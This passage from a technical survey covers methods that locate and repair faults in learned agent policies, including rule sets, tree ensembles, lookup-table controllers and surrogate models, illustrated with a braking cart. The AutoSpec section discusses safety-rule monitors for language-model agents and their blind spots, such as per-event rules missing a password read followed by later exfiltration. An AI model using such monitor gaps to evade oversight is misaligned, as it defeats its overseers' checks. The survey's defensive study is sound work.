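An engineer must change at least one command in the critical set to correct the model, but the set does not indicate which. For the cart with the weak motor and a bound of 1%, the smallest critical set contains all three rules, including R3, because without R3 the cart stops at (1, 3). Correction sets exclude R3 because the cart must still take some action when a rule no longer applies.

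The method can also remove unnecessary outcomes from the remaining commands and narrow variables' ranges. For the cart, both outcomes of R1 must stay because the crash probability would be only 0.1% without the motor failures.

The paper's demonstration of fault localisation is less convincing than its account of the method. In the example, two processes toss coins and move a shared counter up or down until it passes a limit. The researchers biased the coins towards 0 and searched for the smallest set of commands that makes an all-0 result more than 50% likely. The set they found left out the command that raises the counter, which they took as a hint that the coin toss was faulty. But with fair coins that result has a probability of 55.56%, so the correct protocol breaks the same bound.

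### AutoSpec: repairing rules that judge an agent

Language-model agents often run under a separate set of safety rules. These rules judge the agent's actions but do not choose them, so their faults are missed hazards and false alarms. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing such rules from examples. Each rule is a condition on a single event, built from yes-or-no predicates such as "destructive command" or "temporary file". The rules classify a trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events.

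The method starts with rules written by experts and traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the rules on the traces and collect the mistakes. A missed unsafe trace calls for a broader rule and a false alarm for a tighter one. For each mistake, record which rule fired and which predicate failed.
2. Use inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, to find the simplest combination of predicates that covers the missed traces but not the false alarms.
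3. Turn these predicates into possible edits. An added condition or exception tighten a rule. Removing a condition broadens it, and a new rule can cover a missed case.
4. Score each edited rule set on all the labelled traces, and keep the best one if it improves on the current rules.

In the paper's main example, a rule flags every network call, including harmless ones by package managers. The method first adds an exception for package managers. It then finds a script that steals credentials through a subprocess. The rule on network calls does not detect this, so the method adds a rule for events that involve both reading credentials and contacting an external host.

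AutoSpec can correct conditions that are too broad or too narrow and add missing rules. Wrong actions and bad priorities do not arise, because every rule has the same action and one rule is enough to flag a trace. If the library of 16 to 24 predicates cannot express a distinction, editing the rules cannot fix the mistakes that depend on it. Ma and colleagues point out that these mistakes show where the library needs a new predicate.

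The data consist of 191 traces of agents running code and 100 traces of simulated household robots. The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe traces that are flagged). The experts' rules raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe trace on the code traces, while on the household traces they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe traces. AutoSpec increased F1 from 0.70 to 0.98 on the code traces and from 0.49 to 0.93 on the household traces.

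These gains are probably overstated. The paper presents them as results on held-out traces, but they are identical to the scores on the traces used for refinement, and the household figures cover all 52 unsafe traces in the data. In a separate test, the method learned from 70% of the traces and reached 0.96 and 0.84 on the other 30%. The 0.96, which is for code, may still be too high, because a language model generated the safe code traces from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security predicates.

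When Ma and colleagues replaced inductive logic programming with a simpler ranking of predicates, F1 on the code traces fell from 0.98 to 0.20. When they allowed only one edit at a time, F1 was 0.72, which suggests that many mistakes need several coordinated changes. The full method's run in this comparison matches a run that started from a rule flagging nothing, so the scores probably reflect how well the method builds rules more than how well it repairs them.

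Fault localisation is also limited because people label whole traces, so the scoring does not check whether a rule fires on the event that made the trace unsafe. This hardly matters for the code traces, which average 1.4 events, but it matters more for the household traces, which average 5.1. The rules also examine one event at a time, so detecting a hazard such as reading a password and later sending it out requires a predicate that tracks earlier events.

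### Kintsugi: repairing rules that drive an agent

*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repairs rules that choose the agent's actions. It stores the policy in a knowledge base whose separate layers include facts about objects, the preconditions and effects of actions, rules for choosing actions, recovery from failures, and goals. In the household tasks, an ordinary program goes through the rules in order of priority and follows the first one that matches. The program uses no language model while the agent is acting, and it can trace every action to particular entries in the knowledge base.

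After a batch of runs, a language model reads the traces, guesses which layer is at fault and proposes an edit. A program rejects the edit if it has the wrong format for that layer or refers to something undefined. A verifier then tests the edited knowledge base on the tasks the edit should fix and on a protected set of other tasks. It accepts the edit only if success on the protected set does not fall. Success on the target tasks must also rise, or stay the same while another measure chosen in advance, such as the number of invalid actions, improves.

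In one example, an agent has to put an object into a cabinet. It carries the object there but keeps trying to put it in while the door is closed. The accepted edit adds a rule to open a closed container at the destination. The defect was a missing rule, which BugAssist cannot find. Kintsugi can propose the missing rule because its editor is allowed to add entries as well as change them.

The main test used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. Starting without any rules for choosing actions, Kintsugi added 13 rules in three rounds:

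| Round | Tasks repaired | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picking up and placing objects | 0 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| 2 | Using a light | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| 3 | Cleaning, heating and cooling | 0 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

No round broke a task that earlier rounds had solved. The final success rate was 100%, compared with 94.8% for the best earlier system in the paper's comparison. But the three groups add up to 134 games, the same number as in the paper's headline result, so the 100% measures how well the method repaired known failures. Cao and colleagues caution against reading it as open-ended generalisation.

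Kintsugi had a much smaller lead in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 52% against 51%. Cao and colleagues explain that the agent often can't see the product details that decide success. Editing the rules can't help the agent make distinctions based on details it can't observe. In RoboSuite, a robot simulator, the policy succeeded in 68 of 75 attempts, and the failures were concentrated in a few harder tasks, especially hanging up a tool. The verifier rejected some edits that brought the tool closer to the right position but didn't complete the task.

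The verifier runs a finite set of tests, so a policy it accepts may still be incorrect. The protected set can change from one edit to the next, so a later edit could undo an earlier repair without detection. An edit can also succeed when the language model has identified the wrong layer, because a new rule in one layer can compensate for a fault in another.

Another difficulty is that when a task needs several missing parts, the success rate cannot show whether any one of them is right until the last is in place. In a run with a weaker language model, GPT-4o, the verifier accepted all ten of the model's edits, but the success rate stayed at zero through the first nine. After the tenth, the agent solved all 134 games. The verifier kept the first nine edits because they filled gaps that it had been set up to check for.

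### From one failure to a general rule

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, report much weaker results for rules written in ordinary language. They tested two language models with 7 billion parameters on text games and kept the models' weights fixed. Rules written by people raised the success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%, so the agents were able to follow useful advice. Rules learned from the agents' own traces brought no reliable gain over the original instructions:

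| Source of the learned rules | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step traces | −1.88 points |
| Comparisons of two actions from the same state | −1.25 points |
| Repeated search with the prompt optimiser GEPA | +1.25 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero |

Ray and Goyal also examined 32 of the learned rules by hand. Seven were sound strategies that an agent could carry out, nine were too general, and sixteen were shortcuts, wrong, or malformed. They explain that comparing two actions may show which is better in one state, but a rule must also specify when the advice applies and what the exceptions are.

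The cart has the same problem. A replay shows that braking at (4, 3) prevents the crash. The rule "brake at distance 4" is too specific, since a cart that starts from rest at distance 9 still crashes after holding speed at (3, 3). The rule "brake at distances 3 to 5" is too general and stops the cart short of the wall. Finding the right condition, speed 3, requires comparing the crash with runs where holding speed was harmless.

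Several differences could explain why Kintsugi did better. GPT-5.5 wrote Kintsugi's edits, whereas in the GEPA test the same small model played the games and revised the rules. Kintsugi's rules also run exactly as written, but a language model may misread or ignore an instruction. Ray and Goyal tested their rules on new games, while Kintsugi's ALFWorld score comes from the games it had repaired.

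## Decision trees and Boolean circuits

Three rules are enough to control a cart, but harder tasks need far more distinctions than anyone would want to write down or read. Some learned policies make thousands of distinctions and still work like a rule set, because they compare inputs with fixed thresholds and look up stored values. An engineer can list the stored values that produced any decision, and a solver can compute exactly how changing one of them would affect that decision.

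### Leaves that add up

A *decision tree* is a branching series of tests such as "is d below 3?", and each branch ends in a *leaf*. In a policy, each leaf stores one number per action. A *tree ensemble* adds the numbers from several trees, and the policy takes the available action with the highest total. The two trees below, one for distance and one for speed, together make the same decisions as the cart's three rules.

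| Tree | Leaf | Accelerate | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | d at least 6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Distance | d from 3 to 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Distance | d below 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Speed | v = 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Speed | v below 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At (4, 3), only the second and fourth leaves are active and affect the decision. Their values add up to 0.3 for accelerating, 0.9 for holding speed and 0.6 for braking, so the cart holds speed, which is the fault.

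Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, describe the same structure geometrically. The tests on the path to a leaf define a box of states, and the boxes of several active leaves overlap in a smaller box. These smaller boxes cover the whole state space without overlapping. Within each one, the policy takes the same action in all states that have the same available actions.

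Cascioli and colleagues use ensembles of 20 trees with up to five tests on each branch. Each ensemble has at most 640 leaves, of which exactly 20 are active in any state. A faulty decision can therefore be traced to 20 leaves, but all 20 contributed to the total, and the trace does not show which of them is wrong.

### Repairing the leaves

Cascioli and colleagues built a debugging loop that repairs the active leaves:

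1. Fuzz the policy to find runs that end in a violation.
2. Find the faults in those runs, using TarjanSafe.
3. Change the leaf values so that the policy takes a different action in every faulty state found so far.
4. Repeat until no new faults appear, then run a verifier. If it finds another unsafe run, go back to step 2.

Step 3 is an optimisation problem. Let ν(l, a) be the value that leaf l stores for action a, let ν′(l, a) be its new value, and let L(s) be the set of leaves active in state s. The solver minimises the total change,

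Σ over l and a of |ν′(l, a) − ν(l, a)|,

subject to one constraint for each fault (s, f), where f is the faulty action:

Σ over l in L(s) of ν′(l, f) < max over a ≠ f of [ Σ over l in L(s) of ν′(l, a) ].

Some other action must get a higher total than the faulty one. The maximum is not linear, so the solver uses a binary variable for each alternative action. If the variable is 1, that action must beat the faulty one, and at least one variable must be 1. This makes the problem a mixed integer linear program. Leaves that are not active in any faulty state cannot help, so the program omits them.

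For the cart's fault at (4, 3), holding speed leads braking by 0.9 to 0.6, so the leaf values must change by just over 0.3 in total. The solver can lower the values for "hold", raise the values for "brake", or do some of each, in either leaf. All these repairs cost the same, but they can have very different effects:

- If the solver lowers "hold" by 0.31 in the leaf for speed 3, the cart brakes at (3, 3), (4, 3) and (5, 3) and behaves as before everywhere else. This is the repair that worked best for the rule set.
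- If the solver lowers "hold" by 0.31 in the leaf for distances 3 to 5, the cart also brakes there at lower speeds, because "hold" now totals 0.49 and "brake" 0.6. This has the same effect as making R2 always brake, which stopped the cart too early.

Each repair removes all three faults, although the loop has found only one, because the three faulty states share the same two leaves. The program has no constraint that protects correct decisions, such as holding speed at (5, 2). It relies on small changes doing little damage, but in this example two changes of equal size do very different amounts of damage. The solver may therefore change a leaf that an engineer would not call faulty.

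The new action may also be unsafe, because the constraint excludes only the faulty one. If "accelerate" had totalled 0.7 at (4, 3), the smallest repair would have been to raise it by just over 0.2, and the cart would still have entered (1, 3). The loop corrects such mistakes in later rounds. Here it would identify accelerating at (4, 3) as a fault too and keep both constraints, leaving braking as the only option.

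### When no leaf values work

Suppose a boat can steer only left or right, and its policy's decision trees test its speed but not its position. Steering left near the left bank is a fault, as is steering right near the right bank. If the boat has the same speed near both banks, the same leaves are active and the policy must steer the same way, so no choice of leaf values can remove both faults.

When the constraints cannot all be satisfied, the solver returns a set of them that contradict one another, but would not if any one were dropped. The method trains a small new tree that sends each faulty state behind these constraints to a different leaf. The new leaves start with the value 0, so adding the tree changes no decisions. The solver then runs again on the larger ensemble. The same contradiction cannot recur, and only finitely many are possible, so the process must end.

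The method can therefore repair a missing distinction, which BugAssist could not do for rule sets, but only if the missing distinction makes the constraints contradictory. If the cart had only the distance tree, a single action, braking, would still be safe throughout the band from 3 to 5. The solver would make the cart brake there at every speed, and the policy would still not take speed into account.

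### Safety and goal-reaching after repair

Cascioli and colleagues trained their ensembles to imitate neural policies and tested the loop on 47 instances from 13 domains. They measured the percentage of starting states from which the policy could cause a violation and the percentage of sampled runs that reached the goal. When there were enough starting states, they used 10,000 for debugging and a different 10,000 for evaluation.

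They compared the loop with a simpler repair called *penalty trees*. For each fault, this method adds a tree that subtracts a large number from the faulty action's total when the agent is in the exact state where the fault occurs. Penalty trees fix every known fault and change nothing else, so the comparison shows how far the leaf changes carry over to faults that the loop never found. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

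| Instance | Unsafe starts, before | Leaf changes | Penalty trees | Goal reached, before | Leaf changes | Penalty trees | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga, aircraft parts (5 jigs) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 69.4 | 100 | 88.3 | yes |
| Truck, one-way (30, 20) | 100 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0 | 98.8 | 4.7 | timed out |
| Truck, one-way, icy with parking (30, 20) | 99.9 | 21.1 | 99.7 | 46.2 | 46.2 | 46.2 | timed out |
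| Truck, two-way, icy (15, 10) | 100 | 0 | 99.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 17.2 | yes |
| Follow Car (0.4 s steps) | 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100 | 77.6 | out of memory |
| Blocksworld CI | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 92.8 | yes |
| Blocksworld CA | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 | 92.7 | timed out |

The leaf changes generalise well in most domains. In the one-way truck instance, the loop fixed 11,349 faults. The leaf changes left 1.2% of starting states unsafe, compared with 95.3% for penalty trees for the same faults. This suggests that faults in different states often come from the same leaves, as they do for the cart.

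In Blocksworld, repairing shared leaves also changed correct decisions. In the CA variant, goal-reaching fell from 91.8% to 37.4% when the loop ran without verification and to 37.3% with it, because the repaired policy moved blocks in cycles. The CI variant had only one known fault. A penalty tree for that decision removed every unsafe start and kept goal-reaching at 92.8%. Repairing the shared leaves instead made the policy no safer than the penalty tree did and reduced goal-reaching to 77.7%.

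Cascioli and colleagues report that making policies safer reduced goal-reaching only in Blocksworld, but their results also show it falling from 17.2% to 13.8% for the icy two-way truck. In several other instances, the policy never reached the goal before or after the repair, so having fewer unsafe starts does not make it useful.

A verifier proved the final policy safe in 9 of the 47 instances and ran out of time or memory in 27. In another 9, the loop produced no repaired policy because the fault analysis ran out of memory or the solver ran out of time. The loop stopped on the remaining 2, where no safe policy exists. In theory, the loop always ends with a safe policy if the state space is finite, every starting state is safe, and time and memory are unlimited.

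Fuzzing alone usually gave the same safety figures as fuzzing followed by verification. The clearest exception was an icy two-way truck instance in which 45.9% of starting states were still unsafe when fuzzing found no more faults. Verification found further counterexamples, which the loop used to reduce this to zero. Only the Beluga instances needed extra trees. The one with five jigs needed 19 in addition to the original 20, and the solver took 45 hours.

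*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, introduced the main verifier used in these experiments by extending predicate abstraction from neural policies to trees. Schubert and Höller make more direct use of the trees' structure. They use binary decision diagrams to combine the boxes in which the policy takes each action, then follow whole sets of states forward at once. On existing tree-ensemble benchmarks, their method verified more policies than predicate abstraction and did so in less time. Better verifiers of this kind could settle some of the 27 open cases.

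### Controllers made of lookup tables

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, train a policy that compiles into a Boolean circuit. It computes an action in four stages:

1. Compare each input with a list of thresholds and record a 1 for each threshold that it reaches. With speed thresholds 1, 2 and 3, a speed of 2 becomes 110.
2. Feed these bits into small lookup tables. Each table reads six bits and stores one output bit for each of the 64 possible combinations.
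3. Feed the output bits into a second layer of tables.
4. For each part of the action, such as the force at one joint, count the 1s in a group of output bits and convert the count to a number.

Lookup tables are not differentiable, so Kresse and Lampert use approximate gradients to learn both the table entries and the connections. The trained controller needs no multiplication and runs on a programmable chip in a few clock cycles.

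The thresholds divide the input space into boxes called *policy cells*. All states in a cell produce the same bits and therefore the same action. A faulty decision belongs to exactly one cell, even if the inputs are continuous. An engineer can also trace the decision back through the connections. In the standard controller, the first layer has 1,024 tables with six connections each, so it reads at most 6,144 threshold bits. A threshold that no table reads does not affect any action.

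### ReachECO: searching backwards for a repair

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which repairs such controllers one cell at a time. ReachECO begins with boxes that contain all the starting states. For each box, it applies the action of the cell containing that box and computes a new box large enough to hold every state that could follow. It splits the new box along any cell boundaries the box crosses and continues from the pieces. It also checks the states that the system passes through between decisions.

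A box fails if the next step from it could cause a violation or enter a region that the method has already shown to be lost. Each failing box B becomes an *obligation* (B, h), which requires that some choice of actions keep the next h steps from B safe. The number h starts at 1. For an obligation (B, 2), the method looks for an action that is safe in B and leads only to boxes that also have a safe action.

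If it finds none, it is too late to act at that point, so the method replaces the obligation with one for the box the system came from and increases h by 1. If the cart had a controller of this kind, the first failing box would contain (1, 3). No action there prevents the crash, so the method marks that box as lost and goes back to (4, 3) with h = 2. Holding speed or accelerating leads to the lost box, but braking leads to (2, 2), where the cart can brake again. The controller must therefore brake in the cell that contains (4, 3). TarjanSafe also identifies the decision at (4, 3) as the fault.

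A successful search produces a constraint that lists all the safe continuations found, and a solver then looks for one action per cell that satisfies every constraint. Constraints may conflict: if the boat's cells distinguish speeds but not positions, one constraint may require the boat to steer left in a cell where another requires it to steer right. The tree method would add a new distinction, but ReachECO keeps the cells and turns the conflicting constraints back into obligations one step earlier, where the boat may still be able to choose another course. Constraints that have reached the starting states cannot go back any further, so if they conflict, the method returns "unknown".

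The repair leaves the original lookup tables alone and adds a small circuit beside them:

new output(x) = old output(x) + Σ over repaired cells q of g_q(x) · Δ_q

g_q(x) is 1 if the input x is in cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction stored for that cell. The controller has already computed the threshold bits that identify the cell, so the patch only has to combine them. The correction is exactly zero outside the repaired cells, so a patch cannot damage decisions in other cells the way a changed leaf can. It also cannot repair similar faults in cells that the search never reached.

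### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties, including *soundness*. Soundness means that if the method returns a controller and the environment model is correct, no run from the starting states causes a violation within the period checked. If the set of reachable states stops growing, the guarantee holds indefinitely.

*Termination* means that the method always stops, either with a certified controller or with "unknown". The proof requires finite numbers of cells, actions and steps, and a solver that always finds a joint repair if one exists. Ordinary retraining on counterexamples may continue indefinitely.

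*Completeness* means that the method finds a certified repair whenever a controller with the same cells and actions could pass the verifier's checks. It does not cover safe controllers that the verifier cannot prove safe because its boxes are larger than the true sets of reachable states. It also requires a search through every action, which Kresse and colleagues call "largely aspirational". In practice, they try a limited list of actions, so the method can miss a repair that needs an action outside that list.

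None of the three properties guarantees the smallest repair. Finding the smallest repair is NP-complete even in simpler games with finitely many states, so the solver accepts the best one it has found after 60 seconds.

### Three control tasks

In adaptive cruise control (ACC), a car must not hit the car ahead. In Docking2D, a spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its dock. In Car2D, a car must steer between obstacles.

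| Task | Inputs | Controllers certified | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 2 | 5 of 5 | 153 on average | 19 s on average |
| Docking2D | 4 | 3 of 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15, 23 and 65 min |
| Car2D | 4 | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 s |

In ACC, the original controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. After a repair that used the known safe region, none crashed, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The safe region for this task has a simple formula based on braking distance, much like the cart's. Even when ReachECO was given only the definition of a collision, as in the table, most of the repaired cells lay close to the boundary of that region. This is good evidence for the localisation, because a fault is a decision that takes the system across this boundary.

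ReachECO also changed less of the controller than retraining did. When both methods were given the safe region, ReachECO changed the output in 8.2% of states, while retraining the same kind of controller on counterexamples changed it in 96.9%. When ReachECO was not given the region, it changed 12.6%. Another retraining method, STLGym, changed 41.4% and produced no controller that was safe in every simulated run. REASSURE, a patching method for ordinary networks, changed only 1.2%, but it started from a safer network, and the available verifier could not check the patched one.

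The percentage of cells changed understates the size of the Docking2D repairs, because the total includes many cells that the spacecraft never enters. Even the patch that changes 3,309 cells alters less than 0.001% of the total, but its circuit is almost as large as the controller itself, adding about 6,400 lookup tables to the controller's 6,900. An engineer could check each change in a five-cell patch, but could hardly do so with 3,309 cells.

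In Car2D, the original controller caused no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier reported a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that these cells may contain rare faults or may have failed only because the verifier's boxes were too large. A changed cell is therefore not necessarily faulty, since ReachECO may have changed it in response to a spurious counterexample.

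The tasks also differ in how far the searches had to go. In Car2D, 1,358 of the 1,453 searches went only one step ahead, and none went further than three. ACC with its full set of starting states needed searches of 11 steps or more, which were feasible only when the method tried only full braking or already had the safe region. With a smaller set of starting states, storing lost regions reduced the average time from 163 seconds to 29, and using the exact safe region reduced it to 3.

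### Formula neural networks

A *formula neural network* first converts the state into yes-or-no conditions. Each unit in the next layer is an "and" or an "or" of some of these conditions, so it is a logical formula that is either true or false in a given state. The network then scores each action a in state s:

score(a) = b_a + Σ over formulas i of W_(a,i) · φ_i(s)

Here φ_i(s) is 1 if formula i is true in s and 0 otherwise, W_(a,i) is the formula's weight for action a, and b_a is a constant. The policy takes the available action with the highest score. When a decision is faulty, an engineer can list the true formulas and see how much each added to the score. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues) covers performance and verification but not repair. The optimisation that Cascioli and colleagues use for leaf values should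 also work here, applied to the weights of the true formulas instead of the values of the active leaves.

Putrich and colleagues trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural policies, called teachers, on 26 planning benchmarks. Some learned only which action the teacher chose, while others learned the value the teacher gave every action. The table shows the best network for each benchmark, giving priority to proofs of safety. The verifier had 24 hours per policy.

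| Policy | Goal reached | Failed | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (teacher) | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula network, learned choices | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network, learned values | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The networks that learned choices performed as well as their teachers, and the verifier reached a verdict on 12 of them instead of 5. Most verdicts were "unsafe", which is useful for fault localisation because each comes with a counterexample. The networks that learned values were easier to verify but much worse at reaching goals. Where the verifier could handle both kinds of policy, formula networks were often at least ten times faster to check, and in one case the time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43.

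These figures come from networks that used yes-or-no conditions from the environment model, such as the conditions under which an action is possible. When Putrich and colleagues instead gave the network one condition for every value of every variable, the average formula for networks that learned choices had 47 conditions instead of 6, and the verifier timed out more often. But the shorter list may lack a distinction that the policy needs. The cart's model includes the wall, the speed limits and perhaps a goal such as "within 2 of the wall". A network with only these conditions could not distinguish (3, 3), where the cart must brake, from (10, 3), where it need not.

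Short formulas also do not make the whole policy easy to read, because each network has between 128 and 512 formulas and the chosen action depends on a weighted sum of all the true ones.

### Can these policies replace ordinary networks?

Kresse and Lampert ran the most demanding test of performance. They trained weightless controllers on five simulated walking and running tasks and compared them with ordinary networks. The table gives the median total reward over ten controllers of each kind.

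| Task | Ordinary network | Weightless controller |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The weightless controllers matched ordinary networks on four of the tasks but scored 35% lower on HalfCheetah. One of the four was Humanoid, whose input consists of 376 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, so a policy that looks up stored bits can handle hundreds of inputs. However, all five tasks supply such measurements directly, so the results do not show that these controllers could work from camera images.

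The evidence for tree ensembles and formula networks is narrower. Both learned by imitating neural policies, so an engineer would still have to train an ordinary neural network first, though the finished agent would not need it. Their benchmarks also describe the state as a list of variables, mostly whole numbers.

Repair methods have not kept up with the performance of these controllers. With 63 thresholds for each of its 376 inputs, the Humanoid controller has 64³⁷⁶ policy cells. Each faulty decision belongs to exactly one cell, but finding and repairing the faults would require tracking sets of states through a 376-dimensional space. The largest systems that ReachECO has repaired have four inputs, and Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more inputs the most important remaining challenge.

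## Readable surrogates for neural policies

Most learned agents still run on ordinary neural networks, where any weight may have influenced a decision. An engineer can apply the methods for rules and trees to such an agent by fitting a *surrogate*, a simpler, readable model that imitates the network. The engineer can then look for the fault in the surrogate and check whether the finding also holds for the network.

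### Copying a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which copies a network into a decision tree that a verifier can handle:

1. Run the network, or in later rounds the current tree, and record the states it visits.
2. Look up the network's action in each of these states and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
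3. Draw a training set from the data, favouring states with a high weight w(s).
4. Fit a tree to the training set and return to step 1. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

The tree's mistakes take it to states that the network never visits, and step 2 supplies the right way to recover from them. The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward that the network can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is the reward if it takes action a first. The weight is high where a wrong action would be expensive. In practice, these values are often the network's own estimates, so a state whose danger the network underestimates may get too little weight.

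Bastani and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of the game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. A solver found a starting position from which the tree loses. When they made the paddle slightly longer, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

The tree replaced the network, so the proof covered the policy that played. *VESPA* trains the policy as a tree from the start, so it doesn't need to copy a network. But *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a copied tree performs poorly if a tree cannot approximate the network well, so some networks have to stay in use. When a network stays in use, its surrogate provides only evidence about it.

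### From the surrogate's fault to the network's

The argument for blaming the network has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The surrogate violates the specification because of a decision made by one of its rules.
2. The network takes the same actions as the surrogate in the relevant states.
3. Therefore, the network also violates the specification, and the rule describes the faulty decision.

A verifier can prove the first premise. The usual evidence for the second is *fidelity*, the share of test states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. However, fidelity is an average over all the test states, and the relevant states are those on the failing run.

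Suppose a network drives the cart according to the three rules, except that it brakes at (3, 3), (4, 3) and (5, 3). This network is safe from every state in the safe region. We then fit a tree to the network, but the tree can test only the distance. Between distances 3 and 5, the network holds speed in nine of the twelve states, so the tree holds speed in all twelve and reproduces the original rules R1, R2 and R3. It agrees with the network in 41 of 44 states, or 93%, but it crashes from (10, 0). If we analysed the tree, we would attribute the crash to holding speed at (4, 3), where the network actually brakes.

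The opposite error is more dangerous. If the network follows the original rules and the surrogate brakes in those three states, fidelity is again 93%, but the network crashes even though the surrogate is safe.

Even a high-fidelity surrogate can diverge from the network during a run, because small error rates add up over many steps. If a surrogate agrees with the network on 99% of steps and the errors are independent, it matches the network throughout a 100-step run with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

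In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. The surrogate may match the network perfectly in most runs and make its errors in a few, which may be the ones that fail. This is a real risk because the surrogate has few examples of states near a violation, which a good policy seldom reaches. Bastani and colleagues prove that fidelity can even favour the wrong surrogate. They construct a task in which one surrogate almost always agrees with the network but earns no reward, while another disagrees much more often and earns nearly the maximum.

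Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, report one of the more thorough recent checks of a surrogate. They copied the networks of teams of five to seven simulated drones into decision trees, with an average fidelity of 97.9%, and checked the trees against 18 specifications using the model checker PRISM. The trees satisfied 16, including a 1% limit on the probability of a collision. Their collision probability was 0.3%.

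To allow for the trees' errors, Farooq and Iqbal assumed that a drone sometimes takes a random action instead of the one its tree chooses. This assumption treats the errors as independent, and they do not claim it is cautious. They therefore also simulated the original networks, and the results differed from the verified ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. For collisions among seven drones, the verified bound was 0.41% and the simulated rate was 0.38%.

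This is good evidence that the trees give roughly the right collision rate, but localisation also requires the trees and networks to collide in the same situations for the same reasons. If each collision results from one bad decision in a flight of up to 200 steps, the trees' errors could outnumber these decisions by more than a thousand to one. The trees could therefore misrepresent every decision that leads to a collision and still have a fidelity of 97.9%.

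How closely a surrogate must match the network also depends on the specification. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that imitates a network controlling a continuous force. The tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes, but it switched rapidly between a few levels of force, while the network changed the force smoothly. The tree could therefore violate a specification that limits sudden changes in force, even if the network satisfies it.

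### Replaying violations on the network

The best answer to these problems is to replay every counterexample on the real policy and use the spurious ones to improve the surrogate.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, built this check into a tool called Synthify. Its surrogate, or *proxy program*, consists of one or a few linear formulas. For a car that has to stay near the centre of a road, the proxy is

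steering = 0.207 · angle − 0.313 · distance from the centre − 0.272.

The original controller is a network with three layers and 750 neurons. Synthify works as follows:

1. Start with random coefficients, try small random changes to them, and move towards the changes that bring the formula's output closer to the network's. Repeat this many times.
2. Choose one part of the specification, such as "the car is never more than 2 metres to the left of the centre". Usually choose at random, but sometimes take the part that earlier searches came closest to violating.
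3. Search for an input that makes the proxy violate this part.
4. Test the input on the network. If the network violates the specification too, report the violation. If not, adjust the coefficients using this input and continue.

Shi and colleagues tested Synthify on eight simulated systems. It found a violation in all 50 searches on each system, while PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool that runs the network throughout, found one in 54.5% of its searches on average. Without the adjustment in step 4, Synthify's success rate fell to 87.5%.

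The table compares the proxies' average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the average number of spurious violations in 50 searches.

| System | Average error | Spurious violations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| Quadcopter | 0.10 | 6.3 |
| Four-car platoon | 0.11 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 0.14 | 4.4 |
| Eight-car platoon | 0.18 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| CartPole | 0.31 | 1.6 |
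| Oscillator | 0.40 | 0 |

The least accurate proxy produced no spurious violations, while the second most accurate produced more than any other. Eight systems are too few to establish a trend, and some may be easy to make fail. But the results give no reason to use average error instead of replaying violations.

Shi and colleagues suggest that developers could also use the proxies to understand a controller's decisions, but this needs more caution than using them to find violations. The car's formula steers slightly to one side even when the car is centred and pointing straight ahead. This bias may be an error in the proxy rather than a fault in the network. If the error scale covers the full steering range from −10 to 10, the proxy's average error is about 1.4, five times as large as the bias.

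Replaying a violation can also confirm the crash without confirming the surrogate's explanation. Suppose the cart's network accelerates in every state, while its surrogate follows R1, R2 and R3. Both take the cart from (10, 0) through (4, 3) to (1, 3), and both crash it. According to the surrogate's analysis, braking once at (4, 3) would have prevented the crash. But if the real cart brakes there and reaches (2, 2), the network accelerates again and the cart crashes on the next step. The engineer therefore has to compare the actions as well as the outcomes, and then test the proposed correction on the network.

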